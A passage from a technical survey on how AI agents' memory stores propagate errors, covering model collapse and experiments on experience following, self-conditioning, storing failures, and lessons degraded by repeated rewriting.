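The formula leaves out how a mistake first appears. The note "the tests need version 2" did not come from an earlier stored mistake, so preventing stored mistakes from producing new ones would not have stopped the agent from writing it. Exposure to the note begins in the next session, and a lesson inferred from that session would derive from the note.

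This has a practical consequence for deletion. Let $S$ be the stored lessons, $D$ those descended from a particular parent, and $M$ the stored trajectories. If someone deletes a set of lessons $R$ and does nothing else, the new contents are:

$$S' = S \setminus R, \qquad D' = D \setminus R, \qquad M' = M$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without". If $R$ contains only the parent, all its descendants remain, and so does every trajectory the agent produced under the parent's influence. The engineer who deleted the original line about version 2 removed only the parent.

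The remark follows from the definitions, but it is easy to forget when cleaning up a store. The damage need not be permanent, because someone with a record of the descendants can delete them too, and a trajectory that the agent never retrieves again does no further harm.

### Models trained on their own output

A similar loop occurs when developers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. Repeating this can make each generation worse than the last, which researchers call model collapse. This depends partly on whether developers keep the original human data.

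In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to the original data. In a simplified mathematical version, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the $i$-th generation adds an amount of error proportional to $1/i^2$, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

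In a third version, the training set grew just as fast but consisted only of model output. The error still rose without limit, though more slowly, so having more data did not explain the difference on its own. The original data limited the error, much as the verified half of the store does in the model above.

Later work is less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of model-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an error that stays below a limit may also stop falling. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on model-written data, but that a high enough proportion of real data prevents instability.

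Checking the output is another remedy. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have shown that a verified subset of model-written data can work much better than the unverified whole, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines verification with accumulation by retraining the same base model on all the verified data gathered so far.

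The comparison with agents is loose. Training averages over a large dataset, whereas an agent reads a few records at a time, so one unlucky retrieval can matter much more. Developers can also reuse the original data in every round of training, while an agent may get only a few verified records, and only at particular moments.

The lesson about imperfect checks does carry over to write gates. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a verifier moves collapse elsewhere without eliminating it, because the model gradually comes to match the verifier's errors. Similarly, a write gate may accept few wrong records on average but still accept one kind of mistake every time. For example, a gate that checks only whether tests pass cannot distinguish a wrong explanation from a right one. For that kind of mistake, $a$ equals $b$, and the gate does not protect the agent.

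## Experiments on agents that reuse their own past runs

The arithmetic above assumes that an agent makes more mistakes after it reads wrong records, and then stores those mistakes. Xiong and colleagues tested this assumption on three agents. They gave each agent a store of past runs and a long series of tasks, and varied only the rule for adding new records.

### Three agents and four rules for adding records

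EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and read four past runs before each one. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It worked through 2,000 traffic scenes and read one past run for each. A path counted as a success if it stayed close enough to the one in the dataset. The CIC-IoT Agent uses measurements of network traffic to classify it as one of 34 types, nearly all of them attacks. It worked through 1,200 cases and read three past runs for each. All three agents retrieved the runs whose tasks most resembled the current one.

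AgentDriver started with 180 records and the other two with 100. Each agent then followed one of four policies:

- Fixed: the agent keeps its starting records and never adds any.
- Add all: the agent stores every run.
- Model-judged: a language model decides whether a run was good enough to store. For EHRAgent, this write gate only checked whether the agent itself had declared the task finished.
- Judged against the truth: the agent stores a run only if the result matches the known answer or, for driving, comes close enough to it. Xiong and colleagues call this human evaluation, but the comparison was automatic and stood in for a careful human reviewer.

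The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right and the number of records it ended with.

| Policy | Health records | Records | Driving | Records | Network traffic | Records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 16.89% | 100 | 40.53% | 180 | 60.25% | 100 |
| Add all | 13.04% | 2,411 | 32.48% | 2,125 | 60.00% | 1,300 |
| Model-judged | 31.35% | 1,881 | 37.03% | 1,161 | 60.67% | 1,083 |
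| Judged against the truth | 38.86% | 1,012 | 50.94% | 1,178 | 63.33% | 860 |

All three agents did worst when they stored every run and best when runs were checked against the ground truth to decide which to store. The difference was large for health records and driving but only about three percentage points for network traffic, so the harm from storing mistakes depends heavily on the task.

The truth-based gate kept wrong records out and gave the agent a growing supply of correct ones, but the table does not show how much each effect helped. For health records, the agent was less than half as accurate with the fixed store as with the truth-based gate, even though the fixed store held only correct runs. Most of that difference must come from having more good examples, because the fixed store had no bad ones to remove. An agent in ordinary use could not apply the truth-based gate, since it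 would need to know the right answer to every task it had just attempted.

With the model-judged gate, the agent answered roughly 750 health-record questions correctly but added about 1,780 records, so more than half of those records must have been wrong. Surprisingly, it still did almost twice as well as with 100 correct records. One possible reason is that a program that gives a wrong final answer can contain a lot of usable code, such as the right way to look up a patient's admissions. In driving, where the model-judged gate let in a smaller share of failures, the agent did worse than with the fixed store. A record's overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help or harm when the agent reuses it.

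### Following past experience

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by experience following, their name for the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a retrieved record more closely when the tasks are more alike. They measured the resemblance between tasks and between outputs separately. For EHRAgent's programs, they used software that detects copied code. For driving, they used a score that falls as the distance between two paths grows:

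$$s = e^{-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two paths as lists of coordinates. Identical paths score 1, and a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.37. In all three agents, output similarity rose with task similarity as the store grew.

By itself, this correlation is weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so a competent agent could show the same pattern even if it ignored its records.

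Xiong and colleagues ran a second comparison, only on AgentDriver, that gives much stronger evidence. For each policy, they let the agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the stored path in each with the correct path from the dataset. The tasks, retrieved scenes and number of records stayed the same, so any difference in performance had to come from errors in the stored paths.

The agent did worse with its own paths than with the corrected ones almost from the start. Under the add-all and model-judged policies, the gap widened as the agent did more tasks, as expected if stored errors produce further errors. With corrected paths, the agent did about equally well under these two policies even though one stored far more records, so the size of the store mattered little once the errors were gone.

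Under the truth-based policy, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own successful paths than with the correct ones. Perhaps the model can adapt its own paths more easily than a human driver's, but the experiment did not test this.

Xiong and colleagues also put random errors into a fixed memory store. Performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though the agent added no new records. A wrong record can therefore do harm without spreading to new ones, because the agent keeps reading it.

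### Results with newer models

Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model far behind the best models of late 2026. Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw similar trends. But they compared only the fixed store with the truth-based gate, with and without deletion, and left out the add-all policy. The repeats therefore confirm that verified records help stronger models, but they did not test whether unverified records hurt them.

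Wang and colleagues ran a related experiment in October 2026 with three newer models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), WebShop (finding products in a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments, also in text). One agent stored every training run, successful or not, together with its outcome. After ten rounds of training tasks, the researchers froze the store and tested the agent on new tasks, putting up to five past runs in its input.

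This agent did better than an agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from 4.7 to 23.3 percentage points, and the average success rate rose from 40.6 to 53.5 percent.

This result could be consistent with the add-all result, although the two look like opposites. Wang and colleagues compared a full store with no store, whereas Xiong and colleagues compared a full store with a small one of mostly reliable examples. Storing everything could be better than storing nothing and worse than selecting carefully. Wang and colleagues also kept each run's true outcome with its record, so a failure did not look like a success. That difference may matter a great deal, but they did not test a version without the outcomes.

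Newer agents still sometimes fail by following their records. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent that failed in 93 of 510 test episodes. In 41 of those failures, at least a quarter of the positions it moved to were within a centimetre of a stored position. On a task that involved tightening a nut, all six failures reused stored positions for more than half of their movements, but so did all 14 successes. Reusing positions helped when they suited the task and hurt when they did not, so a rule against copying would have removed the benefit as well as the harm.

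### A model's own mistakes in its input

A long record of past runs can distract a model even if every step in it is right. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of mistakes in an experiment where a model looked up one number per turn and added it to a running total.

An early mistake makes every later total wrong, so simply marking the totals would exaggerate the effect of past errors. The researchers instead checked each update. If $\hat{S}_t$ is the total that the model reports on turn $t$ and $v_t$ is the number for that turn, the turn counts as correct when:

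$$\hat{S}_t - \hat{S}_{t-1} = v_t$$

Suppose the model reports 40 when the true total is 45, and the next number is 7. An answer of 47 counts as correct because the model added 7 to its previous answer. By this measure, a past mistake lowers later accuracy only if it makes the model worse at looking up or adding numbers.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which shows that a long input alone lowers their accuracy. Three of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. Wrong answers in the history made even these models less accurate, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

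Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the Qwen3 reasoning models did not show this effect. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have treated each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that written reasoning alone is not enough to prevent it.

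Asking the Gemma 3 models to check their previous answers helped at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. Earlier turns can be dropped in a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent with a memory store often needs information from much earlier.

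The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could maintain a simple counter where they failed to maintain the running sum. The counter only required adding one, while the sum required a lookup and two-digit addition.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its earlier attempt or may have no better idea, and the annotations don't show which.

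In newer experiments with inserted wrong answers, Nam and colleagues used the spatial problems described earlier. They also gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro programming problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. Five wrong solutions in the history reduced accuracy by a further 36 percent on average. In three smaller models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10 to 42 percent after one inserted mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five.

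Repetition also made the models more consistent. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B each science question 50 times. When its input repeated a wrong answer ten times, the model answered each question the same way all 50 times. Some systems estimate how reliable an answer is by asking a model several times and checking whether its answers agree. That check would have been useless here, because the repeated mistake had produced the agreement.

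Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues inserted wrong answers into practice problems and rewarded small models for answering correctly anyway. When the test history contained the model's own apparent mistakes, accuracy was 43 percent higher than after ordinary training of the same kind. But the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own new mistakes over several attempts. They had learned to ignore a bad history, which helps when reading old records but does not help them find the right answer.

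### Mistakes that a model corrects only in other people's work

These experiments make it hard to tell whether a model repeats a mistake because it cannot recognise it or because it does not check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "The answer is 3", and the model replied. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there.

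A model that corrects the user's mistake but not its own must have had the knowledge to correct both. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{own error})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{user's error})}$$

For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 60 percent of the user's errors but only 21 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. If it did equally well in both cases, the blind spot would be zero.

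The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without special training in reasoning, and it appeared across tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 percent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, were almost absent from the ordinary training sets he examined but common in text from reasoning models. When he added "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, which often included corrections, reduced it by 76 percent. The models could evidently correct these mistakes with only a small prompt.

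The effect is much smaller, or at least harder to demonstrate, with mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent. This is a lower bound on how often they overlook a mistake they could have caught, since they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the others.

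Lubinsky and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in people with mild memory impairments, who mistook their own errors for correct answers more often than they mistook the experimenter's. The mechanisms are probably different. Generating an error may have left people with a stronger memory of it, whereas the models had not generated the inserted errors and responded only to where the text appeared.

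It is unclear which of Tsui's conditions a memory store resembles. An agent writes its own notes, but they return as finished text in its input, much like a message from someone else. Tsui notes that his design cannot separate the effect of who made a mistake from the effect of where it appears. The experiments by Nam and colleagues are closer to a memory store, because the model's supposed mistakes were in completed replies and the model then wrote a new answer. The user's mistakes did at least as much harm as the model's own. They reduced accuracy by 39 percent in spatial reasoning and 45 percent in programming, compared with 37 and 36 percent for the model's supposed mistakes. On controversial claims, the model's own apparent words had more influence than the user's. In open-ended writing, five apparent earlier replies also reduced the variety of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini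 2.5 Pro much more than one suggestion from the user did.

These results make it doubtful that an agent could protect itself just by labelling its notes as someone else's. The label may help, but none of these conditions included a statement that the answer was wrong.

### Should agents store their failures?

Storing only successes could reduce the harm from wrong records, but it would also discard the information that an approach has failed, and the agent might try it again. Several studies have compared memory stores with and without records of failures.

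In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of memory on shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Synapse stores past runs as examples. Agent Workflow Memory stores routines taken from successful runs. ReasoningBank, their own method, has a model judge whether each run succeeded and then write short pieces of advice. The model is instructed to write strategies after a success and pitfalls to avoid after a failure.

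*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Anchor, which picks out important decisions from a finished run, labels each as one to repeat or correct, and writes a lesson about it. Before storing the lesson, Anchor tests whether the lesson pushes the model in the intended direction.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without lessons or records from failures. ReasoningBank, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anchor used Qwen3.5-27B.

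| Memory method | Tasks | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Synapse | WebArena shopping | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena shopping | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena shopping | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Anchor | ALFWorld | 86.8% | 96.3% |

The differences on the shopping tasks are small. The test had fewer than 190 tasks, so with failures added, ReasoningBank solved about six more tasks, Synapse two more, and Agent Workflow Memory four fewer. Chance could easily explain the changes for Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory, and possibly all three. Anchor's gain of more than nine points is better evidence that lessons from failures can help.

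Other studies reached similar conclusions on slightly different questions. Yang and colleagues found that an agent did worse on operating-system tasks without its consolidated records of failure. Their method keeps only the failures that tend to be followed by good results when the agent retrieves them. These records took up 27 percent of the filled memory slots for operating-system tasks and 43 percent for database tasks. The method also saves the first success after a failure, so the agent can see how it recovered. These successes took up less than a tenth of the filled slots, but removing them also reduced performance.

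*MAGE* (2026) reports the opposite ablation, which removed the agent's own successful reasoning and kept a separate "teacher's" corrections of past failures. Results fell on all five benchmarks, which shows that an agent needs more than a list of corrected mistakes. The ablation does not measure how much the corrections contributed.

Wang and colleagues let their agent choose how to use past runs for each new task. One option was to study failed runs and write a warning, with a successful run for contrast if there was one. The agent chose this option for 14 to 29 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. When the researchers forced Qwen3-Coder-Next to use a single form of guidance for every task, warnings were never the best choice. Lessons from failure seem to be useful for some tasks, but not as the only guidance for all of them.

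### Why some methods gain and others lose

The format of the record is one likely reason. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory present past behaviour as something to imitate, so an agent given a failed run in the same format may imitate the failure, as experience following would predict. ReasoningBank turns the failure into advice about what to avoid, so an agent that follows the advice should not repeat the mistake. Ouyang and colleagues give roughly this explanation, but the methods they compare differ in more than format, so the comparison cannot show that the format made the difference.

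Advice can misfire too. Yin and colleagues measured this by returning to the decision that a lesson came from and asking how the lesson changed the model's choice. If $a$ is the original action, $P(a)$ is the probability that the model chooses it without the lesson, and $P^m(a)$ is the probability with the lesson in the input, the effect is:

$$\Delta p = P^m(a) - P(a)$$

A lesson about a mistake should make $\Delta p$ negative. For example, if an agent wrongly put a dirty plate in the cupboard, and the lesson lowered its chance of doing so again from 60 to 20 percent, $\Delta p$ would be −0.4.

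Yin and colleagues tested 2,785 candidate lessons from ALFWorld, looking only at the verb that began each action. Most lessons had little effect. Some of the others worked as intended, but some lessons from failures made the failed action more likely, and some from successes made the successful action less likely. One possible explanation is contextual entrainment. A warning against an action has to mention it, and the mention alone may make the action more likely.

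Screening out lessons that had little effect or the wrong effect seems to matter as much as having lessons from failures at all. The agent completed 61.2 percent of the tasks without memory and 73.4 percent when it stored every candidate lesson. With the screening, it completed 83.8 percent using only lessons from failures and 96.3 percent using both kinds. Most of the improvement over no memory therefore came after the researchers added the screening.

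Another problem is that a failed run contains many good decisions. *PEARL* (2026), which concerns training rather than memory stores, gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps. An agent correctly looked up how an app worked, then rejected 13 of the 14 requests it was supposed to reject. The run counted as a failure, but the same lookup appeared in successful runs. A lesson to avoid everything in the failed run would have discouraged this useful step. The training method does not penalise behaviour that also occurs in successful runs. A memory store could similarly label only the missed request as "failed" instead of the whole run.

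### Marks and corrections

The clinical evidence suggested that errors do the most harm when nothing marks them as errors, and that they can help when the learner remembers a trustworthy correction. The agent experiments support the first idea fairly well. The best evidence is the comparison with corrected driving paths, because it changed only whether the stored paths were right. The running-sum experiments and the inserted wrong answers also support it. But all of these experiments compared unmarked errors with correct answers or with no answer, so they don't show how much harm an error does when it stays in the input but is marked as wrong.

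The evidence for the second idea is encouraging but indirect. ReasoningBank and Anchor benefited from failures after labelling them, but they also rewrote them, and Anchor tested the rewritten versions. Any of these steps could explain the benefit. A label also works only if the model acts on it, as the lessons that backfired in Anchor show.

Ouyang and colleagues came closest to varying the labels themselves. The model that judged ReasoningBank's runs was right 72.7 percent of the time. The researchers then simulated judges of different quality by flipping a chosen share of the true labels. Performance was best with perfect labels but changed little when between 10 and 30 percent were wrong. The method may cope well with wrong labels, or the labels may matter less than they appear to, because the model that writes the advice can identify what went wrong from the run itself. The test was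 also short, so bad advice had little time to accumulate.

None of these experiments varied marking and correction separately. Researchers could do this by storing the same failed runs in four forms: unchanged, marked as failed, with the right action beside the wrong one but no indication of which is which, and with both the mark and the right action. The third form would put the agent in much the same position as a patient for whom BLEAK and BLIND both come to mind. If the clinical account carries over, the agent should do worst with the first form and best with the fourth. If it did as well with the third form as with the fourth, marks would matter less than the clinical evidence suggests.

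Even a perfect system for marking mistakes would work only if somebody noticed them. The robot agent in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* learned to place a pen in a holder from seven successful runs. In four of them, the task registered as complete while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The agent wrote in its notes that such an adjustment could precede success "without proving its exact mechanism", but recommended it anyway. The robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 test episodes. The agent may not have learned why the earlier runs succeeded, and labels based on outcome would have marked all seven as successes.

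## Experiments on agents that rewrite experience into lessons

When a model rewrites an agent's records as lessons, it can introduce errors into the agent's memory even if every record was correct. Several well-known memory systems do this rewriting after every task.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied this step with puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program must pick out certain objects, such as the largest object or those inside a frame, and then change them, for example by recolouring or moving them. The puzzles fall into six families according to which objects the program must pick out. The researchers generated the puzzles by computer, so they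 had a correct solution to each.

### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

GPT-5.4 solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. Zhang and colleagues then showed it the same 19 puzzles one at a time, each with its correct solution, and had it update a store of lessons after each one. After ten rounds, the model tried the puzzles again with the lessons in its input and solved about 54 percent. The paper's abstract says the model "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but the results section gives 54 percent as its accuracy, and the figure shows 10 of the 19 solved. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18.

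The solutions were correct in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model turned them into lessons. The fall from 100 percent is harder to interpret because the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved. A model that solves some of these puzzles only some of the time will tend to score lower on a second attempt, with or without memory.

Ten runs on the 19 puzzles give a better estimate. The model averaged 70.0 percent with lessons it had written all at once and 55.8 percent with lessons it had updated after every puzzle. The researchers also expanded the test to 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least five of ten runs.

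| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

If the 33 puzzles include the original 19 and the scoring was the same, GPT-5.4 averaged at most about 65 percent on those 19 without memory. Much of the headline fall would then come from the choice of puzzles. The 20-point loss on the wider set is smaller but more trustworthy.

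The last column is more worrying. GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles after the first round of lessons. Bad luck cannot explain this, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time has only about one chance in a thousand of failing it ten times in a row. GPT-5.4's average hardly changed because it solved the other 22 puzzles about 83 percent of the time. The average alone does not show that the lessons made some puzzles easier and left the model unable to solve others.

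### Longer runs and other models

A more capable agent might manage its notes better. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in a general-purpose coding agent with the largest reasoning budget available, and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
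| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models did better with memory at first, then got worse. According to the paper's caption, every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it. Measuring the fall from the best score also exaggerates it, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. It is fairer to compare the first and last columns, where two models ended lower, one level and one higher. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026.

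The same pattern appeared in other tasks. On WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was 64 percent with lessons from eight past runs and 20 percent with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined.

The length of the notes does not seem to be the cause. When Zhang and colleagues padded the input to about 790,000 tokens with unsolved puzzles, GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6.

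A different instruction recovered much of the loss. The researchers used GEPA, a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the best, on a store that had been through ten rounds of updates, and accuracy rose from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. The best prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule". This fits the prediction from the amnesia experiments that errors do less harm when they are marked as errors. But the prompt cast doubt on every lesson, including the correct ones, so it is a cruder remedy than marking only the wrong ones.

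### Which part of the update does the damage

Rewriting could make a memory store worse in three ways: the model might lose information when it first turns a solution into a lesson, let old, flawed lessons influence new ones, or degrade lessons by editing them repeatedly. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one per update, and varied what it could see or do when it updated the store. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles.

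| What the model did at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Rewrote the stored lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without editing any | 64.0% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the correct solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, the model solved 38.6 percent. Updating memory 400 times in the usual way raised that by less than five points, while keeping the solutions themselves raised it by 38 points.

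In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, banning edits to old lessons gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. These figures suggest that having old lessons in the input does more damage than editing them, although Zhang and colleagues call editing the most damaging single step. An old lesson in the input seems to influence the next lesson much as an old wrong answer influences the next answer.

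However, hiding the old lessons does not always help. When the model received eight puzzles per update, it did slightly worse with the old lessons hidden. Because it could not see which lessons it had already written, it also stored nearly five times as many and eventually exceeded its context window. Zhang and colleagues suggest that old lessons both bias new ones and show where new material belongs, and that the bias matters more when updates are frequent.

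The 6.6-point gap between the last two rows would come from information lost when the agent first writes a lesson. The gap is only about three puzzles out of 50, so it may be partly chance.

Less frequent updates improved accuracy. Over ten runs with the default method, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2 percent with one puzzle per update, 47.8 percent with eight and 59.0 percent with 32. A model given 32 solutions at once is more likely to identify which ones belong together.

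### How a correct record becomes a wrong lesson

The first failure Zhang and colleagues describe is misgrouping, in which a model draws one lesson from records that have little in common. After ten rounds on the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, GPT-5.4's store contained a single entry. The entry was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside.

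That method works for one kind of puzzle. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of a certain colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote an eight-line program that got all ten test grids right. With the entry in its input, the model followed the lesson even though the examples made the correct rule plain. It mistook the coloured object for a frame, erased everything and got none of the grids right.

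The second failure is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. According to one entry from the ScienceWorld runs, a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. This is true of boiling and melting but misleading for freezing. The invented coding agent made the same kind of mistake when it turned "the tests need version 2" into a rule for the whole project.

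An experiment with household chores shows how repeated rewriting can strip lessons of the conditions under which they apply. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons from 768 successful runs, and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote the set 200 times using correct records. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 chores with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with no memory. Of the 38 final lessons, 22 mentioned a desk lamp, which matters in only one of the six types of chore, and one began with the instruction to "always illuminate targets". The weakness of the model that did the rewriting must explain part of the decline.

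The third failure is overfitting, in which a lesson describes the examples instead of the method behind them. When the researchers repeatedly showed a model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on small variations.

A lesson can also become too vague. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times on a puzzle that required recolouring the largest object. The first version included "max size" as an example of what to measure. The last contained only "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no mention of size.

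*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the study, suggests why this drift happens. Each update produces text that sounds like a good lesson, given the notes so far. Unusual details are the least predictable part of that text, so they are the most likely to drop out. The next update starts from the result, and nothing corrects it against the original record. Models trained only on their own output have the same weakness. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

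Failed attempts can lead to lessons about things that never existed. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw 200 puzzles along with its own wrong programs. The researchers expected the programs to help it remove bad lessons. Some of the programs contained a line that mistakenly erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model treated this mistake as a deliberate technique and wrote a detailed method for shifting the "strokes" of letter-like shapes. No such puzzle existed, yet two of the five lessons in the final store described the method.

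Rewriting also distorts simpler facts. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) gives examples from three systems that store information about users. One recorded the opposite of what the input said, another left out all the important facts, and the third treated example commands as things that had happened to the user. The paper proposes training the rewriting model, with a second model ranking possible edits by how faithful they are.

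### A fast store and a slow store

Zhang and colleagues draw on a theory of human memory called complementary learning systems. According to *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, the theory holds that the brain has two learning systems that work together. The fast one, usually identified with the hippocampus, stores particular examples. The slow one, in the neocortex, builds general knowledge, partly by revisiting those examples.

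*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a trade-off that explains why people have two memory stores. A network that learns quickly from a single event tends to overwrite what it learned before, while one that preserves earlier learning takes in new information slowly. With two stores, a person can remember today's breakfast without revising their idea of what people usually eat.

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, ask why only some memories pass from the fast store to the slow one. An animal should remember the safe route to a particular water source, but it should also learn which features of a landscape tend to indicate water. Details peculiar to one route won't help it find other sources. Using a mathematical model of the two stores, Sun and colleagues argue that transferring everything would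 make general knowledge worse, so the brain should transfer only what helps it generalise.

An agent that turns every run into a lesson and then discards the run has no fast store. In that respect it resembles a person with hippocampal damage, who may keep a habit or an association after losing the event that produced it. Neither can go back to the event to check whether the generalisation was justified.

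Zhang and colleagues tested the approach based on the theory by giving the model two stores, one for solved puzzles and one for lessons, and letting it choose what to keep. It soon filled the first store but wrote few lessons. The model got nearly all the benefit from reading only the solved puzzles and none from reading only the lessons. An agent that could keep or delete solutions but never write lessons did as well as one without those limits.

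Letting the model choose whether to rewrite is a less reliable remedy than this suggests. Averaged over ten runs, the model did better with optional than with compulsory rewriting at one puzzle per update (49.0 against 43.2 percent), but worse at eight (39.8 against 47.8) and at 32 (55.4 against 59.0). The benefit seems to come from having the solutions to read.

The theory also fits the results imperfectly. Under the theory, a slow learner should see different kinds of material mixed together, because long runs of one kind would overwrite what it learned from the rest. But Zhang and colleagues found that mixing puzzle families or types of chore in one update made the lessons worse. A brain or neural network adjusts slightly for each example, while a language model writing lessons has to fit everything into a few sentences at once and may merge things that should stay separate. The theory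 strongly supports keeping records separate from lessons, but it provides little guidance on how to write a lesson.

### Lessons that last for one task

Wang and colleagues tested a more drastic solution, which they call Anti-Persistence, in which the agent writes lessons but never stores them. The agent keeps the trajectory and outcome of every run. When a new task arrives, it retrieves up to five similar runs and either reads them as they are, extracts useful actions from the successes, draws up a plan from the successes, or writes warnings based on the failures. After the task, it discards whatever it wrote and adds the new run to its records.

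The agent chooses among the four by looking up about ten similar past tasks and giving each option a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the option's average result on those tasks, weighted toward close and recent matches, minus a small penalty for the extra call to the model. $N$ is the number of tasks looked up, $n$ is how many of them used the option, and $c$ controls how readily the agent tries options it has seldom used.

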